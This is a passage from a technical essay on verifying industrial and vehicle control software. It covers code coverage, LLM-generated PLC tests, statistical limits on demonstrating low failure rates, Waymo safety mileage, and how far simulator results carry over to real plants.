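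The two later accounts also differ on which version of the controller ran. The 2023 announcement presents the AI model as robust because the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. The case study reports that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model still worked but the companies chose to replace it. Different controllers would then have run during the 35 days and the following year, although the newer one still ran through a summer and a winter.

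A larger trial began more recently at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several FKDPP controllers were operating the plant's acid gas removal unit, which uses chemicals called amines to strip unwanted gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the controllers were introduced in three phases, with training in a simulator first, and that the plant kept its existing safety functions. The developers also tested how the controllers responded to a range of simulated disturbances, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*.

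Early results from Fadhili show 10–15% lower amine and steam use and about 5% lower electricity use. The announcement mentions changing ambient conditions but doesn't give temperatures or the length of operation, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. The technology has therefore spread to a large gas plant, but Fadhili adds little yet to the evidence from Yokkaichi on reliability.

Engineer Live writes that Yokogawa's controllers can adapt to scenarios not included in their training. Yokogawa itself claims only that its AI can handle new situations "to a certain extent". Neither describes a test that measured the limits of this ability.

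Learned control is becoming an ordinary product feature. In November 2026, Yokogawa announced a version of its main plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, with sales starting on 19 November (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026).

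## How much of the range of operating conditions do tests cover?

Yokogawa's controller ran the Yokkaichi column through a summer and a winter, but the company hasn't published what share of the column's possible operating conditions occurred in that time. Coverage is an attempt to measure that share. A tester lists things that should happen at least once during testing, such as lines of code, combinations of settings or traffic situations, and reports the share that did. The result depends entirely on the list, and the easiest lists to write have little to do with the plant.

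### Lines and branches

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests executed. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that the tests produced, so an `IF` counts twice, once for true and once for false. Branch coverage is stricter because, if an `IF` has no `ELSE`, a single test can execute every statement without covering the case where the condition is false.

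The valve program with the three-second wait has no `IF`. One start on the bench executes all three lines, which gives full statement and branch coverage, yet the pump starts too early when the oil is at −10 °C. The version with a longer wait for cold oil works, but its branch coverage is only 50% because the bench test, with oil at 20 °C, runs only the `ELSE` branch.

A tester can raise that figure to 100% by forcing the temperature input to −10 °C. This runs the cold branch without cooling the oil, so the simulated valve still closes in 2.0 seconds. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the cold branch mistakenly used 2.5 seconds instead of 5.

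| Program | Bench test | Branch coverage | Bench result | Safe at −10 °C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits 3 s | Valve at 20 °C | 100% | Pass | No |
| Waits 3 s, or 5 s below 0 °C | Valve and sensor at 20 °C | 50% | Pass | Yes |
| Waits 3 s, or 2.5 s below 0 °C | Valve at 20 °C, sensor at 20 °C and then forced to −10 °C | 100% | Pass | No |

A reviewer can at least see the unexecuted branch in the second row and follow it up. With a neural network, the reviewer doesn't get even this clue, because the code that runs the network performs the same sequence of calculations for every input. The first test therefore gives close to full coverage whatever the weights are.

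### Combinations of conditions

Many decisions depend on several conditions. For example, a pump may be allowed to run only if the wait has ended, the guard is shut and the tank contains liquid. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation authorities expect for the most critical flight software, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough for the pump: one with all three conditions true, and one for each condition being false while the other two are true. A decision with $n$ independent conditions needs at least $n+1$ tests, while testing every combination takes $2^n$. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

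MC/DC covers only conditions that the programmer wrote down, and it treats each as either true or false. For `OilTemp < 0.0`, one test at −10 °C and one at 20 °C are enough. If the programmer had typed −5.0 by mistake, both tests would still give the same results. The program would then use the short wait at temperatures between −5 and 0 °C, where the valve needs more than three seconds.

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of operating conditions instead of the code. The tester picks a few settings for each condition and makes sure that, for any $t$ of the conditions, every combination of their settings occurs in at least one test. Trying every combination of eight conditions with five settings each would take 271 days at one minute per test. For pairs, where $t = 2$, the number of combinations to cover is only

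$$\binom{8}{2} \times 5^2 = 700$$

Each test covers 28 of these pairs, so a well-chosen set of fewer than 50 tests can cover them all in under an hour.

Testers who cover only pairs of conditions assume that most failures need no more than two conditions together. They can miss a failure that occurs only when cold oil, a worn valve and a late message coincide. Those three conditions have $5^3 = 125$ combinations of settings, and 49 tests can contain at most 49 of them. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, but fewer than 350 are enough, and they take only a few hours on the bench. Choosing the right conditions and settings is harder. If testers leave out oil temperature, or test it no lower than 5 °C, they can cover every triple without ever testing a valve that closes too slowly.

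### Scenarios and operating domains

Developers of automated vehicles usually count scenarios. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is described in words, such as a car driving fast on a straight road. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a speed of 10 to 20 metres per second, and a concrete scenario fixes every value.

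One way to measure coverage is to divide the range of operating conditions into cells and count the cells that contain at least one test. With ten bands of speed, five levels of rain and four levels of road grip, there are 200 cells, and tests that reach 180 of them give 90% coverage. If someone then adds snow as a yes-or-no condition, there are 400 cells, and the same tests, all run without snow, cover 45%. Wider speed bands would raise the figure again, so a coverage percentage means very little without a list of the cells.

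An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. Of these measures, coverage of that domain comes closest to showing how much of the range of operating conditions the tests cover, because it is based on conditions in service. But a company can raise the figure without more testing by narrowing the domain, which is reasonable only if the vehicle recognises the boundary and stops there.

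Zhong and colleagues sort scenario parameters into five layers: the road and its surface, signs and signals, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, and weather and light. Of 24 test methods they compare, nearly all varied the moving objects, but only six varied weather or light, and none is listed under temporary changes. These were mostly academic methods published up to 2021, so they are a poor guide to what companies test now.

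The public safety page of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reports miles driven and crashes, but not the percentage of driving scenarios its tests cover. It does describe one test with a fixed set of scenarios, in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because the set contains only crashes that people had in a desert suburb, it is unlikely to include snow or situations that confuse only software.

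### Tests that language models write

Control engineers often neglect to write tests for individual program blocks and leave testing to factory acceptance or commissioning, according to *Automated Control Logic Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (Koziolek, Ashiwal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, who work at the automation company ABB, gave GPT-4 only the source code of ten blocks and had it write a table of test inputs and expected outputs for each. A tool turned each table into Structured Text, ran it and counted the statements it executed.

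The tests executed every statement in four blocks with simple control flow, but covered much less of some blocks with stored state or timers. In a traffic light controller, they reached only the first of four states because the test programs couldn't let a timer expire. The same limit would have kept them from reaching the point where the valve program starts its pump. This was a fault of the tool, so a better model wouldn't have fixed it.

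The expected outputs were often wrong. For a block that calculates checksums, the tests executed every statement, but GPT-4 had made up the expected results. In one case, nearly half the tests for a number converter failed, which exposed a real fault with negative numbers. For each failure, someone had to work out whether the test or the program was wrong.

Symbolic execution, an older method, calculates the inputs. It treats each input as an unknown, collects the conditions along one path through the program and uses a solver to find values that satisfy them. It would find a temperature below zero for the cold branch almost at once. But the number of paths can grow too quickly in a complex program, and Koziolek and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches.

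A test can execute a line without checking its result. Mutation testing measures whether tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program with one small change in each, such as `T#2s` in place of `T#3s`, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail at least one test. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that some test suites for ordinary software had 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%.

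In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) prepared 108 altered versions of 11 Structured Text programs. GPT-5.2's tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests each detected 93 (86.1%). The paper reports 102 for Gemini 2.5 and calls it significantly better, but Gemini's results for the individual programs add up to only 92, so the three models probably performed about equally. On the longest program, a sequencer with many timed steps, GPT-5.2's tests detected five of ten changes, and the other two models' tests detected one each.

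The scores are uncertain. Kabir and colleagues describe the second stage both as running the tests and as having the models predict the outcome. They also count a change as detected whenever the output differs from the expected value, so a wrong expected value could produce a detection when the change had no effect. Even a perfect score wouldn't have exposed the cold-oil fault, because mutation testing checks whether tests detect changes to a program, and the three-second wait was already wrong in the original program.

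Imperfect tests can still help choose between programs. Chen and colleagues had a language model write several versions of each program, repaired those that didn't compile, and used their hidden, model-written tests to select one. On their CycleBench tasks, the pass rate rose from 74.63% for direct generation to 83.31%, though part of the gain came from the repairs. Checking the outputs at every fifth scan, instead of only at the last, still missed 34 of their 157 faulty programs, and the share missed ranged from 12% to 28% depending on which scans were checked.

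### What 10,000 successful runs show

Coverage measures record what happened at least once, but not how often the logic will fail. For that, testers use statistics. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

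With any higher failure rate, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

Suppose the valve program completes 10,000 starts on the bench at 20 °C without a fault. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3/10,000, or 0.03%. In service, 2% of starts happen with the oil below 0 °C, and the program fails on all of them. The true failure rate is 2%, about 67 times the limit. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to the mix of conditions tested, and every test start used warm oil.

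The failure rate in service is an average over the conditions, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$p_{\text{service}} = w_{\text{warm}}\, p_{\text{warm}} + w_{\text{cold}}\, p_{\text{cold}}$$

The bench gives no information about $p_{\text{cold}}$, which could be as high as 1. Even if every start above freezing behaves like one at 20 °C, the lowest limit that the test supports is

$$0.98 \times 0.0003 + 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.0203$$

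or 2.03%. Another million warm runs would bring it down only to just over 2%.

By contrast, 150 starts drawn at random from a year of service would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. They would have to come from the whole year, because 150 starts in one week of July share the same weather and aren't independent. Repeating a test in a simulator can add even less information. If the simulator has no random element and gets the same inputs each time, 10,000 runs will all give the same result.

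### Failure rates too low to test

Standards set rates of around $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour for some demanding safety functions. Supporting such a rate by testing alone takes

$$n \approx \frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 3 \times 10^7 \text{ hours}$$

without a failure. One controller would need about 3,400 years, and 1,000 identical controllers about 3.4 years. Strictly speaking, every change to the program restarts the count.

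Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method can establish very low failure rates without too much testing. They showed that this includes extrapolating from the falling number of faults during debugging. Another proposal was to have separate teams write two versions and run them together. If each version failed in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in $10^8$ hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and proving independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the original problem. There would be even less reason to assume independence if one language model wrote both programs from the same specification.

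Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian statistics, which start with a degree of belief and update it with evidence. Suppose that at the start every failure rate $\lambda$ seems equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $s$ hours is

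$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\; t\,e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

When $s = t$, this probability is one half, so a controller that has run for a year without a failure has only an even chance of running for another year without one. Much higher confidence has to come from other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with similar systems or a formal proof. Littlewood and Strigini thought that such evidence helps, but not enough to support claims of the very lowest failure rates.

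Later Bayesian work tries to say how much it helps. Zhao, Robu and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), object that the usual calculations ignore everything known before the test starts. They add that knowledge, but in the most pessimistic way consistent with it. A simplified version shows the effect. Let $\theta$ be the probability, judged from reviews and proofs, that the program can't fail at all. If it can fail, assume the worst case, a rate just above the target $r$. After $n$ hours without a failure, the remaining doubt is

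$$P(\text{rate} > r) = \frac{(1-\theta)\,e^{-rn}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-rn}}$$

With $\theta$ at 90%, the doubt falls to 5% after $0.75/r$ hours, a quarter of the time that testing alone requires. With $\theta$ at 50%, it takes $2.9/r$ hours, so the prior evidence saves almost no testing time. For a target of $10^{-7}$, even a $\theta$ of 90% leaves 7.5 million hours of testing.

The conclusion then depends on whether the 90% is justified. A reviewer who had checked the valve program against its specification might well have chosen 90% without knowing that the specification came from a measurement in a warm room. More hours of testing on the warm bench would have increased the reviewer's confidence without correcting the mistake.

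Requiring less reliability from the generated logic is often more practical. If a simple, independent trip protects the plant, the operator may accept one failure of the logic every ten years. Thirty controller-years without a failure can support the claim that the logic fails no more often than that, provided they include winters.

### Waymo's miles

Road deaths led to the best-known calculation of this kind. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that an automated fleet would have to drive

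$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death to support a claim of being no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers takes more than 11 billion miles, a figure that Zhong and colleagues cite.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 50 million of them in the last three months. That is close to the shorter distance of 275 million miles, but 275 million is enough only if there are no deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to get a statistically significant result for fatal crashes, which it doesn't report separately. Its total also combines many versions of the software.

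Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same mileage gives much clearer results for them.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row implies about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require, published the data for others to check and described the method in peer-reviewed papers. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The results are strong evidence that the cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in those places.

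Waymo drove 89% of the miles in the Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo notes that its data contain no appreciable snow. Averages also hide differences between situations. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it.

Even a very large total can include very little exposure to rare conditions. Waymo (2026) had counted more than 220 million miles by the end of March. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA (2026) confirmed that the resulting recall covered 3,791 driving systems.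 If one mile in a million were flooded, a guess used only for illustration, 220 million miles would include 220 flooded ones. Even with no failures in those 220 miles, the strongest supportable claim would be that the car fails no more than once every 73 flooded miles.

Waymo restricted driving where and when it expected floods. It also paused its service in San Antonio and resumed in September after updates that included flood detection, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

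Driverless cars have also had trouble with temporary changes to the road, the layer missing from the 24 test methods. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). In Denver, a Waymo car drove into a farmers market after treating a moved road-closure sign as the edge of the road, a city official said in Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*.

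Denver is also Waymo's first city with substantial snow. It gets about 56 inches a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. Service in Denver opened to the public in September, after the period that the safety data cover. According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the company hasn't said whether its cars will drive in snow, but has said that they come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate.

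Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) mentions tens of thousands of miles in snow. If that meant 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the benchmark for human drivers in Waymo's snowless cities. Lowering the limit to that benchmark would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, all of them in snow, so miles in Phoenix wouldn't count.

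### Plants and grids

This kind of accounting is easier for road vehicles because the mile is a common unit and US rules require companies to report crashes. Distillation columns and packaging lines have no equivalent unit. The published accounts of the KUKA, Yokkaichi and Aramco projects give no coverage figure for operating conditions.

The certification of the inverters involved in the Blue Cut Fire recorded that they had passed a list of tests, but not what share of possible grid faults those tests covered. It is unclear whether other plant or grid operators calculate this share, publicly or internally.

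Many plants could estimate test coverage from their own records, because they already log temperatures, pressures and loads. An engineer could count how many of last year's starts took place with every logged quantity inside the range tested on the bench. For the valve, bench tests from 0 to 30 °C would cover up to 98% of starts, and the engineer could then examine the rest. The count would still leave out wear and other unlogged conditions.

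## How far does a result from the bench carry over to the real plant?

Counting how many of last year's starts fell inside the tested temperature range shows whether the bench tests covered those conditions, but not whether the bench reproduced them correctly. For example, forcing the temperature reading to −10 °C doesn't make the simulated valve close more slowly.

Singh and colleagues treat coverage as a separate requirement from fidelity, which is how accurately the bench reproduces what it tests. In their scheme, a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. If a test campaign covers every temperature but uses a valve model nobody has checked, it supports only a weak claim about how the plant will behave in winter. Under the same scheme, using real controller hardware doesn't change that, because a hardware-in-the-loop bench can't establish behaviour in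 the field by itself.

### Comparing the simulator with the plant

Engineers validate a model by giving the simulation and the real plant the same inputs, recording the same quantities from each and comparing the results. In their work on drones, Dai and colleagues connect the same controller to the simulator and to the real aircraft, so that differences between controllers don't distort the comparison. They test sudden changes and sweeps through a range of frequencies, because a model can settle at the right value and still respond at the wrong speed.

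They convert each error into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\eta = \frac{0.75\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{(0.75\,\varepsilon)^2 + e^2}}$$

For a curve recorded over time, $e$ is the root-mean-square error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error, usually 5% of the range of the measured curve. An error equal to $\varepsilon$ scores 0.6, the pass mark. The common scale lets a tester combine results for speeds, angles and pressures into one score.

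For a safety limit, the largest error matters more than the average, because an average can hide a short, dangerous error. Suppose the measured pressure in a vessel ranges over 10 bar, so that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 bar. If the simulator is exact for 99% of the samples and 3 bar too low in the other 1%, during a brief peak, $e$ is only 0.3 bar and the score is 0.78. The model passes comfortably, although it is badly wrong when the vessel is most likely to burst.

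A model's domain of validity is the set of conditions in which engineers have compared it with physical equipment and found the errors acceptable. PLCWorld's plant model has no such domain yet for its response times, because Kim and colleagues haven't compared them with physical equipment. The domain also has several dimensions, such as load and season, so comparisons at full load in summer and at half load in winter don't cover full load in winter.

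The conditions under which a bench result holds include the controller's commands. Measurements taken under a hand-written program describe the states that program drove the plant into. A newly generated program may open the same valve twice as fast and produce pressures that no earlier run produced. The gap between simulated and real behaviour can be even larger if a tool selected the program by its simulated score, because this favours programs that benefit from the simulator's errors. Engineers should therefore repeat some comparisons with the program they intend to install.

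### Measuring how close two runs are

Subtracting one curve from the other at each instant can exaggerate the difference. If the real pressure jumps from 4 to 9 bar a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, the error is 5 bar for that tenth of a second, although the curves have the same shape. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore allow a small shift in time as well as in value. In a simplified form of their definition, two runs $y$ and $y'$ are $(\tau, \varepsilon)$-close if for every time $t$ there is a time $s$ such that

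$$|t - s| < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |y(t) - y'(s)| < \varepsilon$$

and the same is true with the two runs exchanged. With $\tau$ at 0.2 seconds, the late jump no longer counts as a 5 bar error.

An engineer can calculate the gap $\varepsilon$ from two recorded runs by finding the difference between each sample and the closest value in the other run within the time window $\tau$. The gap is the largest of these differences. Widening the window can't increase the gap, so a value for $\varepsilon$ means little without $\tau$. Abbas and colleagues also argue that comparing whole runs can expose differences that written requirements don't cover, which is useful because specifications leave out much of a complex system's behaviour.

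An engineer can call the simulator and the plant close only after showing that they agree for every permitted input and starting state, not just in one pair of runs. Abbas and colleagues use falsification to search for the input that makes the two differ most. A safety argument needs an upper bound on that difference, but this kind of testing gives only a lower bound, as Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015) acknowledge in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)*. More comparisons make it less likely that a difference larger than the largest one found exists, but they don't rule it out.

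Results can diverge even before a real plant is involved. Deshmukh and colleagues found two models that differed only in the numerical method used to solve their equations, yet behaved differently enough to violate a settling-time requirement.

### Carrying a safety margin over to the plant

Suppose a vessel must stay below 10 bar and its pressure never exceeds 9.2 bar in simulation, a margin of 0.8 bar. Suppose also that the gap between the simulated and real pressure is at most 0.5 bar. Every real pressure is then within 0.5 bar of some simulated pressure, so

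$$p_{\text{real}} \le 9.2 + 0.5 = 9.7 < 10$$

The plant meets the requirement with 0.3 bar to spare. If the gap between simulated and real pressure were 0.9 bar, the real pressure could reach 10.1 bar, and the simulated result wouldn't show whether the vessel was safe.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If one run meets a requirement, any run close to it meets a relaxed version, and the distance between the runs determines how far to relax it. Limits on the time between two events relax by twice the time shift, because each event can move by that amount. Suppose the pressure must fall below 6 bar within 5 seconds of a relief valve opening, and in simulation it falls below 5.5 bar within 4.0 seconds. If the real run differs from the simulation by at most 0.5 bar and a time shift of 0.3 seconds, the real pressure falls below 6 bar within 4.6 seconds, which meets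 the 5-second limit.

Their measure lets the timeline stretch or shrink but keeps events in order, so a sequence such as "the valve closes, then the pump starts" also carries over. The definition by Abbas and colleagues doesn't preserve order in this way.

When engineers use a chain of models, the gaps add up. If they test the logic on a fast approximation that differs from the detailed simulator by up to 0.2 bar, and the simulator differs from the plant by up to 0.5 bar, the gaps can total 0.7 bar, leaving only 0.1 bar of the margin. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the first kind of gap, between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Its bound varies with the plant's state and the command, so a designer can require a large margin only where the simple model is inaccurate. The guarantee covers only the gap up to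 the simulator, and extending it to a plant would require a second comparison, between the simulator and the plant.

A designer can also build the gap between simulation and hardware into the model. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) verifies controllers against a model whose uncertainty reflects the measured gap, then runs them on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory with small mobile robots. All the hardware demonstrations it presents succeeded, which is encouraging for laboratory robots but weak evidence for a plant that runs for years.

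Noise complicates the argument, because the same input can produce a different run each time. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore require only that the distance $d$ between the two runs is usually small:

$$P\big(d(Y_1, Y_2) < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

Suppose 95% of paired runs differ by less than 0.5 bar, and 99% of simulated runs keep a margin of at least 0.5 bar. At most 5% of runs can fail the first condition and 1% the second, so at least 94% of real runs are safe. That might be acceptable for product quality but is far too low for a safety function. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that at most 0.1% of pairs differ by 0.5 bar or more would take about 3,000 paired runs with no such difference.

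Qin and colleagues use a stricter definition for inputs that someone could manipulate. They take the largest gap over all permitted inputs, because an attacker wouldn't choose them at random.

### Where nobody has measured the gap

Suppose engineers compared the simulator with the pressure vessel only between 5 and 30 °C. The simulator can still run at −10 °C, and it may again show a margin of 0.8 bar. But nobody has measured the gap between simulator and vessel at that temperature, so we can't tell whether the margin is large enough to cover it.

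Knowledge of the physics can sometimes extend it. If an engineer can justify that the gap grows by no more than 0.02 bar for each degree below 5 °C, the bound at −5 °C is 0.7 bar, which still leaves 0.1 bar. At −10 °C it is

$$0.5 + 0.02 \times 15 = 0.8 \text{ bar}$$

which uses up the whole margin. The 0.02 figure is reasonable only while the plant changes gradually. If water freezes in the pipe that leads to the pressure sensor, the reading can become wrong by any amount. Engineers also assume gradual change inside the measured range whenever they rely on comparisons at 10 and 20 °C for a run at 15.

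The same limit applies to a hidden branch that activates only below freezing, because a small gap at 20 °C gives no information about it.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

If the aim is to estimate average performance, the simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every run. It only has to help predict which situations will go well or badly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a statistical method called control variates. They take $n$ situations with both a real result $F$ and a simulated result $G$, add $k$ situations with only a simulated result $G'$, and calculate

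$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i - \beta G_i\big) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

where $\beta$ is a weight chosen from the data. If the real tests happened to include mostly easy situations, the simulator will usually score better on those than on the larger set, and the formula corrects the real average accordingly. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, is

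$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. As the number of simulated runs grows, the variance falls towards $1-\rho^2$ times what the real runs alone would give. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, equivalent to having about five times as many real runs. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%, equivalent to having only a third more. A constant simulator error, such as always reading 2 bar too high, cancels because it appears in both sums.

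*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to robots that handle objects. Researchers often test such robots in only 20 to 40 real trials, and the method gives confidence intervals that remain valid with so few. The method saved a modest but useful 20–25% of the hardware trials, though in one case the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help at all. Badithela and colleagues choose the real trials at random from the same set of situations they simulate.

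Without that random choice, the method can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose an engineer records 50 real starts of the three-second valve program in July and adds 10,000 simulated starts at temperatures from the whole year. The simulated valve always closes in 2.0 seconds. All the real and simulated starts succeed, so the method makes no correction and the estimated success rate is 100%. The true rate is 98%, because the program fails on the 2% of starts with oil below freezing. The comparisons with the real valve miss these failures because they all come from July.

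Luo and colleagues' theory assumes that real and simulated samples come from the conditions of actual use, but they say that data collection in practice often favours particular scenarios. They also warn that an average may not capture what matters for safety.

### The same controller in simulation and on a real machine

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker Nvidia, tested their method on an automated car. A simulator rebuilt each scene recorded on real roads and ran the same driving software in it. For intersections, they used 138 pairs of real and simulated runs, plus 781 additional simulated runs, to estimate the car's average nearest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between the paired results was 0.995, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Road tests alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision.

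This is strong evidence that the simulator can predict that distance in scenes like these. But part of the agreement probably comes from the recordings, because the simulator started with other vehicles where the real car had met them. A high correlation for distance doesn't show that the simulator models tyres or brakes well on ice, and average distance doesn't measure how often crashes happen.

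The same paper reports a very different result for a four-legged robot whose controller had learned to walk in simulation. The researchers measured how closely the robot followed a commanded velocity. Across 200 pairs of real and simulated runs, the correlation was only 0.07, so the simulated runs hardly predicted which commands the real robot would follow badly. Adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance by just 0.3%.

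Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6%. They equate the gain with 38% more real tests, but a 6% cut in variance is equivalent to only about 6% more, so they appear not to have counted the loss of the training pairs.

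The two results show how much a simulator's value depends on the machine and the quantity measured. Neither experiment involved PLC code or an industrial plant, so engineers would have to measure the correlation for their own equipment before relying on this method.

### Digital twins as test benches

A digital twin is a simulation linked to a particular physical machine. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, distinguish three levels of connection. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand. A digital shadow receives data from the machine automatically, and a full digital twin can also send commands back. A shadow is usually safer for testing new control logic, because an experiment on a full twin could move real valves if nobody disconnected the return link.

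A digital twin has an advantage over an ordinary simulator when a plant ages. If a valve closes more slowly as it wears, the twin can use live measurements to update the closing time in its model, and engineers can test the next version of the program against the worn valve. But the measurements cover only conditions the plant has experienced, so a twin that has run from May to September has no data on the valve in January.

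*A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Zhang, Badakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a bench that combines real and virtual cars. The real cars are one-tenth scale and drive in a laboratory space of 7 by 3 metres. A commercial simulator supplies the streets, pedestrians and traffic lights, and all the cars receive sensor data from the same virtual scene. Testers can add virtual cars to a few real ones to create heavier traffic.

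The simplest virtual car calculates its next position from speed, heading and steering angle. Zhang and colleagues consider this too imprecise because it omits the tyres, inertia, friction and the dead zone in the transmission, where a small command produces no movement. They train a neural network on recordings from the physical car to get a more accurate twin. They note that earlier twins learned from data were hard to generalise because they fitted that data too closely.

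Such a network can be a good test bench for driving like that in the recordings. On a wet floor it would have to extrapolate, and its output wouldn't necessarily show this. A full-size car also has different tyres and far more weight on them, so agreement between the small car and its twin doesn't validate a model of a full-size vehicle.

### The Odessa disturbances

Grid operators can't routinely short-circuit a transmission line to check a model, so they rely heavily on simulation, often with simplified models. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical test to check whether a simplified power-grid model gives the same maximum voltage deviation as the full one. If the models pass, engineers can use the simpler one for that purpose, but both could still differ from the real grid in the same way.

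In May 2021 and June 2022, faults at conventional power plants near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants across a wide area to reduce their output or disconnect. The grid lost about 1,100 MW of solar power in the first event and about 1,700 MW in the second. NERC's reports found that models of the solar plants had not reproduced how the real plants behaved.

Many of the inverters responded to rapid changes in voltage or phase, as inverters did during the Blue Cut Fire. The simplified models that grid planners use can't represent all the protection functions involved.

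Engineers can replay the voltages recorded during a fault through a plant model and correct the model. This makes the model valid for similar faults too, but a fault with a different waveform, or new inverter software, would need another comparison.

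## Can analysis of the program reveal dependence on conditions the bench never produces?

A branch that runs only below freezing is still in the program at 20 °C, so an engineer can look for it without cooling anything. This works for conditions that the program reads from a sensor, but those it doesn't read, such as the oil temperature in the original valve program, need a different kind of check.

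### From unchanged inputs to unexecuted branches

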